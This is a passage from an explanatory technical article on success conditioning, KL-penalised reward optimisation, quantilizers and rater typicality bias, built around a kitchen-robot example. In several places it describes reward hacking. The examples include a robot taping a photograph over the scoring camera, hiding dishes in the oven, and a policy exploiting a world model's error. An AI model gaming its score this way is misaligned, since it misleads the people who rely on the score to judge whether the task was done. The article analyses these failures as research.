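A robot that chooses actions at the frequencies in the last column, and washes up as well as people do, produces a clean kitchen on $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 68\%$ of mornings, up from 30%. But breakages rise slightly, from 10% to 10.8%, because the robot washes up in a hurry more often than the households did. A full sink and a broken bowl are both recorded simply as failures, so the robot has no extra reason to avoid breaking a bowl, even though that is worse.

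Several established methods work this way. The Decision Transformer (2021) learns to predict the next action from the history so far and the total reward the attempt went on to earn. The user then asks for a high total. Developers of language models often generate many answers, keep those that pass a check or please a rater, and train the model further on them. Here, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

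### Why the improvement is never negative but can be tiny

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out how much these methods can achieve. He proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

- **Relative improvement:** the proportion by which the chance of success rises if the agent uses the new policy for one action and then returns to its old behaviour.
- **Policy change:** the distance between the new policy and the old one, measured by the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, which is the variance of $\pi_+/\pi_0$ over the actions people took.
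- **Action-influence:** the variance of $Q$ over those actions, divided by $V^2$. It is large when the choice of action makes a big difference to the chance of success.

The proof takes two steps. The formula for $\pi_+$ gives $\pi_+/\pi_0 = Q/V$, so the policy change is $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/V^2$, which is the action-influence. The average chance of success under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/V$, so the relative improvement is

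$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/V - V}{V} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2] - V^2}{V^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V^2}$$

In the kitchen example this is $(0.204 - 0.09)/0.09 = 1.27$, which matches the rise from 30% to 68%. The improvement can't be negative, because a variance can't be negative. In a task with many steps, following the new policy at every step raises the chance of success by at least this proportion.

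The improvement can still be very small. Russo's example has two options, or "arms", that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and an agent that has so far chosen each half the time. Its success rate is 0.5. Among its successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so the success-conditioned policy chooses them in those proportions and succeeds with probability

$$0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005$$

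The gain is 0.00005. Always choosing the second arm would have gained 0.005, so success conditioning captured 1% of what was available.

An agent can repeat the process by collecting new attempts under the new policy and conditioning on success again. When there is only one decision, $k$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $Q^k$, much as guidance raises the influence of a prompt. In the two-arm example, the agent needs about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99% of the time. The kitchen robot's share of clean mornings reaches 80% after its second round and then approaches 90%, the rate for careful washing.

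Developers can measure the policy change by comparing the old and new models, without running new trials. If the two hardly differ, conditioning has gained them little. This all assumes exact conditioning, which a trained model only approximates. For text, where each action has a deterministic effect, Russo bounds the resulting difference in success rate by $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the model's excess training loss. An excess of 0.02 nats could change the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, far more than the gain in the two-arm example.

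### Luck that imitation cannot repeat

The kitchen is clean in the morning in every record the residents select, but a robot that copies the actions in those records gets a clean kitchen only 68% of the time. Part of each recorded success was luck. For example, somebody left the dishes and a guest washed them before breakfast. If the robot leaves the dishes too, it can't ensure that a guest will wash them.

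Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how expensive this can be. In their gambling example, one of three actions always pays 1, while the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The data contain each action equally often. Of the attempts that earned exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used a gamble whose average payoff is −2.5. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies these attempts and earns, on average,

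$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

although the safe action would have paid 1 every time. The proportions imply that the gamble pays 1 half the time, so its other results must average −6. Those losses never appear among the selected attempts. More data wouldn't help, because a larger collection would contain the same proportions.

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when an agent can reliably achieve the result it conditions on. With unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole history $h$, it can do so exactly when

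$$p(\text{next state} \mid h) = p(\text{next state} \mid h, \text{result})$$

for every chance event along the way. In other words, knowing the result must reveal nothing extra about how the dice fell. A return of 1 in the gambling example fails this test, since anyone who learns that the gambler earned 1 also learns that the gamble paid off.

Their remedy, called ESPER, sorts attempts into groups. It trains the grouping so that an attempt's group doesn't help another model predict chance events, then labels every attempt with its group's average return. In the gambling example, each group could contain the attempts that used one action, so attempts that took the bad gamble get the label −2.5 even if they won. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 then always takes the safe action. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER's best success rate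 was 81%, compared with 57% for a Decision Transformer.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an even starker example. One action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. An agent conditioned on a return of 100 takes the first action every time and gets 1 on average. The paper's method instead conditions on a learned summary of the future, and penalises the summary for containing information about chance events. It then estimates the average return for many possible summaries and uses the one with the highest estimate. The paper also points out that ESPER can blend two very different behaviours if they have the same average return, whereas its own summaries keep them separate.

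### When the success label is not the real objective

The gambling result is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which concerns the probability of success rather than the average return. If success means earning exactly 1, the original agent succeeded half the time, and the new one succeeds $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 83\%$ of the time. The average return is poor because a loss of 6 and a loss of 1 count equally as failures.

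Russo describes a label that avoids the problem. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the designer can mark each attempt as a success with probability equal to its reward, so an attempt with a reward of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being marked a success. The success rate then equals the average reward, so the guarantee covers what the designer wants. In practice, designers more often set a threshold and count every attempt with a reward above it as a success.

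A threshold can help or hurt. Compared with the faithful label, the one-step improvement in the true objective changes by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{action-influence of the proxy}}{\text{action-influence of the true objective}}} \times \text{correlation}$$

The correlation is between each action's value under the proxy and its true value. Russo illustrates this with 100 arms. One gives rewards that average 0.9 and are rarely far from that average. The other 99 give rewards that average 0.5 but are often close to 0 or 1. The figures below assume that all 99 have the same reward distribution, taken from the middle of the range he uses.

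| What counts as success | Choices of the good arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The good arm exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others, so conditioning on a result above 0.8 identifies the good arm better than the faithful label does. But the good arm exceeds 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the others, so conditioning on a result above 0.99 selects the volatile arms and leaves the agent worse off than before.

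Labels can also measure the wrong thing. If a camera counts every morning with an empty sink as a success, the robot will learn from households that hid their dirty dishes in the oven as well as from those that washed them.

### Using successful outcomes as a target

So far the agent has copied actions. A designer could instead train a generative model on the *outcomes* of successful attempts and have the agent bring those about, as VIPER did with its expert videos. The agent then has to find its own way to reach those outcomes, and the method it finds may be risky.

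Suppose the residents score each morning out of ten and keep only the records of mornings that scored ten, when the kitchen was spotless. A model trained on these records gives a probability of 0.97 to a spotless kitchen and 0.01 each to a clean one, one with dishes and one with something broken. The robot can wash up by hand, which always leaves the kitchen clean but not spotless. Or it can run everything through the dishwasher at the hottest setting, which leaves the kitchen spotless on 30% of mornings and cracks something on the other 70%.

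| Method | Average log-probability | KL from target |
|---|---|---|
| Washing by hand | −4.61 | 4.61 |
| Hottest dishwasher setting | −3.23 | 2.62 |

Both rules choose the dishwasher. Among mornings that scored ten, merely clean kitchens are as rare as breakages, so the target gives the robot no reason to prefer a merely clean kitchen to a breakage. If the residents kept every morning that scored at least seven, clean kitchens would be common in the target and washing by hand would do well.

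ESPER replaces a lucky return with an average one, but this is harder to do with a picture. Averaging an image of a spotless kitchen with one of a cracked plate doesn't produce a scene a robot could aim for. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER only with returns, and note that averages may suit visual goals less well.

### Labels in the training text

Developers can also attach results to the data when a language model is first trained. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored the training data with a reward model, a program that rates text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the details. Each sentence or line of code received a "good" marker if its score met a threshold and a "bad" marker otherwise. The language model learned to predict text given its marker. To use the model, the researchers started it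 with the "good" marker. In the tests on offensive language and personal information, they also prevented it from producing either marker.

Korbak and colleagues report that this method reduced unwanted content up to tenfold, even with prompts written to provoke it, and preserved performance on other tasks. It also satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary training followed by tuning on feedback, in which the model first learns the unwanted behaviour and then unlearns it.

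A marker on every line can be much more informative than a word that writers use occasionally. Suppose a program marks as "good" 95% of clean kitchens, 5% of those with dishes and 2% of those with something broken. Conditioning on "good" gives a target of 90% clean, 9% dishes and 0.6% broken, whereas conditioning on "ideal" gave an even split between clean and dishes. The model also learns from the bad examples, which avoids the gaps that discarding them would leave.

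But "good" means only that the score passed a threshold somebody chose. One test scored Python code by whether it followed the language's style guide, so a program that followed the guide but calculated the wrong answer would count as good.

### Requests for better results than any in the records

The formula for $\pi_+$ shows why it is difficult to get more than anyone has achieved. Since $Q$ is at most 1, no action can become more than $1/V$ times as common as it was. In the kitchen, that limit is 3.3. A method that people used on one evening in 10,000, and that always worked, would rise to only about one evening in 3,000 after one round of conditioning. It would take more than 70 rounds to overtake careful washing. A method that nobody used would stay at zero after any number of rounds. Russo suggests adding exploration when collecting data, so that new actions have a chance to appear.

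Requests for a record-breaking *result* have a different problem: if no attempt in the data earned a return of $z$, the probability of an action given that return is zero divided by zero. A neural network will still produce an answer, which depends on how it extrapolates. Suppose the quickest household on record cleaned its kitchen in 20 minutes and the residents ask for five. The quickest evenings in the records were probably those with the fewest dishes, so the network may extrapolate to what people do when there is hardly anything to wash. The theorem of Paster and colleagues doesn't cover such requests because it applies only to results that occur in the data.

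An agent can still outperform its records on average by reliably choosing the best behaviour they contain. *Dichotomy of Control* aims to do this. The chess models that beat their sources also relied on good moves already in the data.

### World models that predict success regardless

Training only on successes can cause a different fault in a world model, which predicts what will happen if a robot makes particular movements. Developers use world models to compare plans or train robots without real trials. If the kitchen robot's world model has learned only from records that end with a clean kitchen, it will predict a clean kitchen whether or not the robot washes the dishes. A robot that relies on this model and is also designed to save battery power will then leave the dishes unwashed.

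*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias and defines it as the share of predictions that show success when the robot's actions should lead to failure. The researchers altered successful actions or instructions in six ways, such as weakening the robot's grip or releasing an object too early, and tested 12 model configurations. The table shows how often some of the models depicted ordinary tasks as completed and how often they showed the expected failure.

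| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| The same, after further training | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| The same, after further training | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0% | 87.2% |

The further training, which used mostly successful demonstrations, greatly improved DreamDojo's predictions of ordinary tasks but halved the smaller model's score on failures. Using a larger model didn't help. Wan 2.1 did best on failures, though perhaps partly because its videos were poor. Raters in a pilot study found few of them physically plausible, and a garbled video seldom shows a recognisable success.

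An automated judge produced these scores, and it agreed with people more than 85% of the time. A greater weakness is that the benchmark assumes the altered actions would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered actions in a similar way in a simulator, and on one set of tasks 1,196 of 1,680 altered attempts still succeeded. Some of their alterations were mild, so the benchmark's altered actions may fail more often, but some predictions it counts as optimistic could be correct.

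Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on the 484 attempts that did fail. A model they had trained further on its official data predicted a value above 0.5 for 80% of these, where a higher value means success is more likely. The average was 0.602 for failed attempts and 0.605 for the successful ones they came from. A robot that treated these values as chances of success would gain almost nothing from success conditioning, since it would choose a good action over a bad one 50.1% of the time.

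The likely cause is that each situation in the training data comes with only one action. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can then fit the recorded results equally well without using the action, because the situation already determines which action follows. Their proof doesn't show that training always produces this fault. The robot controller that Sidorov and colleagues examined had also learned from successful demonstrations, yet it correctly predicted most of its own failures in familiar scenes. But it was predicting the results of movements it had generated itself, which may be easier than predicting the results of altered movements.

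### Adding failures to the training data

To fix this, Xu and colleagues propose altering a successful demonstration from a certain moment onwards, with different degrees of severity, and running each version to see whether it still works. They then train the world model on both the failed and the successful altered attempts. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell from 80% to 30% in their main model, and averaged 38% over four training runs. The average values moved apart, to 0.300 for failures and 0.582 for successes, so a robot choosing between an action that fails and one that succeeds would now pick the successful one 66% of the time.

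Lower optimism alone would be weak evidence of a repair, because a model that always predicts failure is never optimistic. On one set of longer tasks, the models gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but they also gave low values to 99% of successes. Even in the successful repair, the share of successes that the model misclassified as failures rose from 31% to 38%. When the researchers labelled every altered attempt a failure, including those that had worked, the average value for successes fell to 0.147.

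The type of failure matters too. In a comparison with 140 failures of each kind, the average values were 0.124 apart with altered demonstrations but only 0.014 apart with failures from a robot's own attempts. Each altered demonstration begins the same way as a successful one, which may help the model learn what made the difference, but the two sets also contained different kinds of failure.

The repair also worked on a real robot arm that had to move a cup. The predicted video of a failing action looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure in 27 of 30 cases before the repair and in 10 afterwards. However, better predictions haven't yet improved the robots' performance. In simulation, the robot's success rate was 96.6% with the repair and 96.8% without it.

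In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved a robot's policy by training it inside the repaired world model. They collected near-successes, in which the robot fails through a small error such as closing its gripper slightly to one side of a cup. With these examples, the outcome in the predicted video matched the real one in 90% to 92% of cases on three tasks, up from 54% to 66% without them. After two rounds of training, the policy's success rate on a real robot rose from 13% to 50% for placing a cup and from 27% to 53% for pushing a cube, with 30 trials of each task.

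In the first round, the policy also learned to move the arm in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model wrongly predicted that this would work. Liu and colleagues ran the policy on the real robot, added its successes and failures to the training data, and retrained both the world model and the policy. The second policy pushed the cube more precisely.

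## Adding a separate judgement of value to the prediction

A success label puts every morning into one of two groups, so a full sink and a broken bowl count the same. The residents can say more by giving each outcome a number: 1 for a clean kitchen, 0 for dishes in the sink and −5 for something broken. The usual way to combine such a score, $u(x)$, with a model's prediction, $p(x)$, is the target

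$$\tau(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p(x)\;e^{u(x)/b}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each outcome starts with its predicted probability and gains or loses according to its score, so the score tilts the prediction. The number $b$ sets how firmly the target stays near the prediction.

With $b = 1$, the three factors are $e^{1} = 2.72$, $e^{0} = 1$ and $e^{-5} = 0.0067$. Multiplying them by the kitchen figures of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 gives 0.815, 0.600 and 0.0007. Dividing each of these products by their sum gives the third row of the table.

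| $b$ | Clean | Dishes | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 54% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% | under 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 96.5% | 3.5% | under 0.001% |

Only the ratio $u/b$ matters, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $b$.

Even the mild tilt at $b = 1$ changes the robot's choice of policy. It now chooses the careful policy A (clean 0.90, dishes 0.10), which has a divergence of 0.26 from the target, over the clumsy policy B (clean 0.20, dishes 0.60, broken 0.20), which has a divergence of 1.21. A likelihood maximiser also prefers A, with an expected log-likelihood of −0.58 against −2.16 for B. But a robot that matched the target and had full control over outcomes would still leave the dishes on 42% of mornings and break something about once in six years.

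### A reward with a penalty for leaving the prediction

Developers of language models use the same combination in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then tune the language model to score highly while penalising it for moving away from its original distribution. Write $q$ for the distribution of outcomes that the agent produces. The quantity to maximise is

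$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[u(x)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible $q$ is exactly the tilted target. The proof puts both terms under one logarithm:

$$J(q) = b\sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)\,e^{u(x)/b}}{q(x)} = b\ln Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \tau)$$

The term $b \ln Z$ doesn't depend on the agent, so maximising $J$ means minimising the divergence from $\tau$, which is zero when $q = \tau$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, which covers an agent that acts over many steps.

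In the kitchen example with $b = 1$, policy A has an average score of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.81, for a total of 0.09. Policy B has an average score of −0.80 and a penalty of 0.06, for a total of −0.86. The totals differ by 0.95, as do the two policies' divergences from the tilted target.

The name "Bayesian inference" comes from reading the formula as Bayes' rule. The prediction is the prior belief, the factor $e^{u/b}$ is the evidence, and the target is the updated belief. A large $b$ makes the score weak evidence. At $b = 1$, it is too weak for these residents, because cleaning every night does no better overall than reproducing the records exactly, breakages included. Cleaning every night scores 1 minus a penalty of 1.20, and both options total −0.20.

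Without the penalty, the best language model would produce only the text with the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that it would be a flaw even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that can write only one thing. They cite work on translation, summaries, stories and computer code in which tuning for reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied. A household has less use for variety. These residents would be content with a clean kitchen every morning, so the penalty is useful to them only if it protects them from something else.

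### How the score compares with the word "ideal"

When the residents prompted the model for an "ideal" kitchen, each prediction was multiplied by how often caption writers use that word for such a kitchen. They used it twice as often for a clean kitchen as for dishes, and four times as often as for a breakage. At $b = 1$, the score's factor for a clean kitchen is 2.7 times that for dishes, only a little better than the prompt's ratio of 2. But it is about 400 times that for a breakage, because the residents could state how much they mind breakages and caption writers had no reason to.

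Lowering $b$ increases the score's influence on the target, just as stronger guidance increases the prompt's. Stronger guidance moved the target towards the showroom kitchen, because writers most often call that kind ideal, whereas a stronger score moves it towards whatever the residents rated highest. The table uses the more detailed records, in which 28% of kitchens were clean and usable and 2% were clean but arranged like a showroom.

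| Target | Usable | Showroom | Dishes | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ideal" | 23% | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| Score of 1 for any clean kitchen, $b = 0.25$ | 90% | 6% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| The same, but 0 for a showroom | 96% | 0.1% | 4% | under 0.001% |

In the second row, the residents forgot to say that they dislike showrooms. Like the phrase "empty sink", their score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of clean kitchen, so usable kitchens stay far more common than showrooms.

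### Why keep the prediction at all

Residents who can score outcomes still have a reason to keep the model's prediction in the robot's goal, rather than telling the robot only to maximise the score. As the second row of that table shows, no list of scores covers everything, and the prediction fills the gaps with what is usual. For example, the robot leaves the kettle on the worktop because kettles are usually there.

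The prediction also limits how far an agent can exploit a mistake in the score, but this limit weakens as $b$ falls. Suppose a program scores the kitchen through a camera. It gives 1 to a clean kitchen but 3 to a photograph of a kitchen taped over the lens, which happens on one recorded morning in a billion. A robot that only maximises the score tapes up the photograph every night. With the tilted target at $b = 0.25$, the photograph appears on about one morning in 100,000. At $b = 0.1$, the factor for the photograph is $e^{30}$, about $10^{13}$, which more than offsets its one-in-a-billion probability, and the photograph appears on 62% of mornings. Someone who tested only the three ordinary outcomes would have expected the lower $b$ to raise clean mornings from 96.5% to 99.99%.

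The protection therefore depends on the size of the error as well as on $b$. It also works only against unusual mistakes. If the camera can't see inside the oven and many households hide their dishes there, the prediction gives the robot no reason to avoid doing the same. The penalty also applies to good ideas that nobody has tried, as well as to strange tricks. An outcome with zero probability under the model stays at zero however highly people would rate it.

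Evidence from language models is less favourable to the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same distance from the original model, models trained with an explicit KL penalty scored higher on the reward developers measured but did no better at what developers actually wanted. In practice, the penalty often had much the same effect as stopping training once the model had moved a set distance. Staying close to the original model may still be good protection, but a designer can get most of that protection without a KL penalty.

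### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with a firmer limit, one that holds however large the error in the score. She called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it ranks the possible actions by score and then picks at random from the top few per cent of some base distribution, such as the actions people usually take. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

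If $D(a)$ is the base probability of action $a$ and $f$ is the fraction the agent picks from, each surviving action becomes at most $1/f$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, whether or not anybody thought of it,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{f}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as an agent that behaves like the people in the records, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much. MIRI reports that no other strategy does better within such a limit on harm.

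In the kitchen example, suppose the score is the chance that there are no dirty dishes in the morning. Careful washing scores 90%, and households do it on 20% of evenings. On one evening in 10,000, somebody throws all the dirty dishes away. Throwing them away scores 100%, and the score doesn't include the \$500 cost of replacing the dishes.

| Agent | Throws the dishes away | Average hidden cost per evening |
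|---|---|---|
| Households | 0.01% | \$0.05 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1% | \$0.50 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% | \$5 |
| Maximiser | 100% | \$500 |

Both quantilizers wash up carefully on all their other evenings, so narrowing the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% gains almost nothing here, and it makes the serious mistake ten times as common. The same limit would keep a 0.1-quantilizer from taping up the photograph more often than once in 100 million mornings, because a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are.

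The bound is useful only if harm is rare in the base distribution. Breakages happen on 10% of mornings in the records, so the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 100% of mornings, which rules nothing out. The base distribution may also contain too few good actions. If households washed up carefully on only 2% of evenings and in a hurry on 38%, the top 10% would be mostly hurried washing, and the robot would break something on about 24% of mornings.

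MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. This may be because the increases in probability multiply. If a quantilizer can make each choice ten times as likely, it can make a plan of ten separate choices $10^{10}$ times as likely. However, quantilizers may avoid a known weakness of agents that aim only for a "good enough" result, which is that they might build a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people hardly ever do.

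Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee is useful. He splits the true value of an action into the stated score and an unstated part. If the unstated part is never positive, and costs the people in the records $k$ on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{f}$$

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. This case covers a score that can be too generous but never too harsh. If the score can also miss large benefits but never large harms, either plain imitation or plain maximising guarantees more. If it can miss both without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

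Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel and stay upright. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than an agent trained to maximise the score. Only the quantilizer that copied the top 1% of hopping attempts was clearly better than imitation. In the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball game satisfied the conditions of the theorem. Carey points out that the guarantee did not strictly apply to his agents, because they learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts and only approximated a true quantilizer.

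### Raters who prefer the familiar

Both methods assume that the score measures what people want. But people can rate something higher because it is typical, and then the score brings back part of the problem it was meant to solve.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like familiar things more and find easily read text more convincing. To measure the bias, they used HelpSteer, a collection of model answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. They measured predictability as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a language model without post-training.

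They did find it more helpful. In the model

$$\text{rating} = \text{true value} + \alpha \ln p(x) + \text{noise}$$

the weight $\alpha$ came to 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation *more* predictable than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than one that was one standard deviation *less* predictable. In samples from four further collections, the preferred answer was also the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time. That evidence is weaker, because these comparisons didn't hold correctness equal, GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one collection, and another mixed several sources.

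Putting the biased rating into the tilted target gives

$$\tau(x) \propto p(x)^{\,1+\alpha/b}\; e^{u(x)/b}$$

The power above 1 acts like a low temperature, making already common outcomes more likely. If we treat a kitchen morning as a single token, $\alpha = 0.57$ at $b = 1$ turns the target of 58% clean and 42% dishes into 48% clean and 52% dishes. At $b = 0.25$, the share of clean kitchens falls from 96.5% to 85%. Lowering $b$ further would raise that share, but only because these residents care enough about a clean kitchen. If it were worth 0.3 to them instead of 1, the bias would outweigh their preference, and dishes would be more likely at every value of $b$.

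The size of the effect on real text is less certain than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured $\alpha$ on the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In an answer of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. Their data therefore show that raters tend to favour predictable answers, but not that this tendency explains most of the variety that models lose in post-training.

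Later work raises doubts about that larger claim. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, through each stage of post-training. In the version trained to reason step by step, the variety of meaning in the answers fell by 62% of its original level during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers. It fell by only 4% during the next stage, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the general assistant version, the losses were 38% and 23%. In both versions, most of the loss came before any preference data was used. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger first loss to examples written by only two other models. Those models had been through post-training and could have passed on a bias from their own raters, so the result doesn't rule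 out preference data as a contributing cause. Jang and colleagues likewise trace the collapse they measured to instruction tuning, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for some tasks. None of these studies repeats the measurement on HelpSteer, so the finding of bias itself still stands.

Many ratings now come from language models, which might also favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of small models as both writers and judges of short stories. Post-training made the stories' words 7% to 25% less surprising on average, as measured by a model from the other family. But when the judges were asked which of two stories was better, post-training made none of them even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable one, although with only ten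 story prompts the true figure could be up to about 2.7 points for a typical pair. One judge already slightly favoured predictable stories before post-training. Changing the question to which story was more *creative* had a larger effect. The trained judges then failed a basic check, and one of them chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

A designer can at least warn human raters about the bias. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people judged which of two images matched a description. They were told not to favour an image for being more common, realistic or attractive unless the description called for it. Most pairs of raters agreed fairly well. This kind of instruction is easier to follow when raters can check the images against a description than when they are judging which kitchen somebody would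 like.

### Where the score comes from

The residents can supply the judgement in several ways, which differ in how much work they take and in what they miss.

| Method | Cost | Whose wishes it records | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or editing generated outcomes | Many judgements, and usually a reward model to extend them to new cases | The raters', who may not be the users | Typicality bias, and errors in the reward model |
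| Filtering samples | Extra samples for each one kept | Those of whoever sets the test | Faults the test doesn't check |
| Stating outcomes to exclude | A few sentences | The writer's | Anything the writer didn't think of |

Ratings are the only one of the three that records degrees of preference. Raters usually compare two outcomes, and developers convert the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

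$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

The kitchen scores of 1, 0 and −5 would come from people who choose a clean kitchen over dishes 73% of the time, and dishes over a breakage 99.3% of the time. The method infers how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose, so it can't distinguish between a resident who always picks the clean kitchen but wouldn't much mind the dishes and one who desperately wants the kitchen clean.

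Raters also often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. If every comparison had one right answer and raters made independent mistakes, 72% agreement would mean that each was right about 83% of the time. But some of the disagreement must come from people wanting different things, and a single score averages their preferences. The raters in such projects have often come from only one or two parts of the world. In the kitchen, the residents can solve this problem by doing the rating themselves, though this takes work.

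Editing takes longer per picture but gives more information. A resident who moves the kettle back in a generated picture shows exactly what was wrong with it, and can produce a picture of a kitchen that the generator would never have drawn. But people mostly correct what they notice, so the rest stays as the model predicted it.

Filtering needs no training. The model draws outcomes until one passes a test. If 30% of its pictures show a clean kitchen, it takes about 3.3 attempts on average to get one. A related method draws several pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. With ten pictures, the chance that at least one shows a clean kitchen is $1 - 0.7^{10} = 97\%$, close to the probability under the tilted target at $b = 0.25$. This method also shares the quantilizer's guarantee, because drawing ten pictures can't make any outcome more than ten times as likely. The method fails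 when the model's samples have too little variety. If post-training has put clean kitchens 14 nats below dishes, the residents would have to go through about a million pictures to find a clean kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues partly remedy that by asking the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. On creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when the model was asked for one at a time. A filter then has more answers to choose from, but the residents must still choose among them.

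Exclusions are the easiest value judgements to write. In the formula, an excluded outcome gets a factor of 0 and every other outcome a factor of 1. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear but may otherwise talk as before. People who would argue about the kettle can probably agree that nothing should be broken. But excluding breakages leaves a kitchen target of 33% clean and 67% dishes, so the robot still has no information about which of the remaining outcomes to aim for.

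A strict exclusion also makes every risky policy look equally bad. In the household records, careful washing broke something 2% of the time and hurried washing 30%. Both have an infinite divergence from a target with no breakages, so a matching robot can't choose between them. A finite penalty such as −5 lets it prefer the smaller risk, but then somebody has to decide how to weigh a broken bowl against clean dishes.
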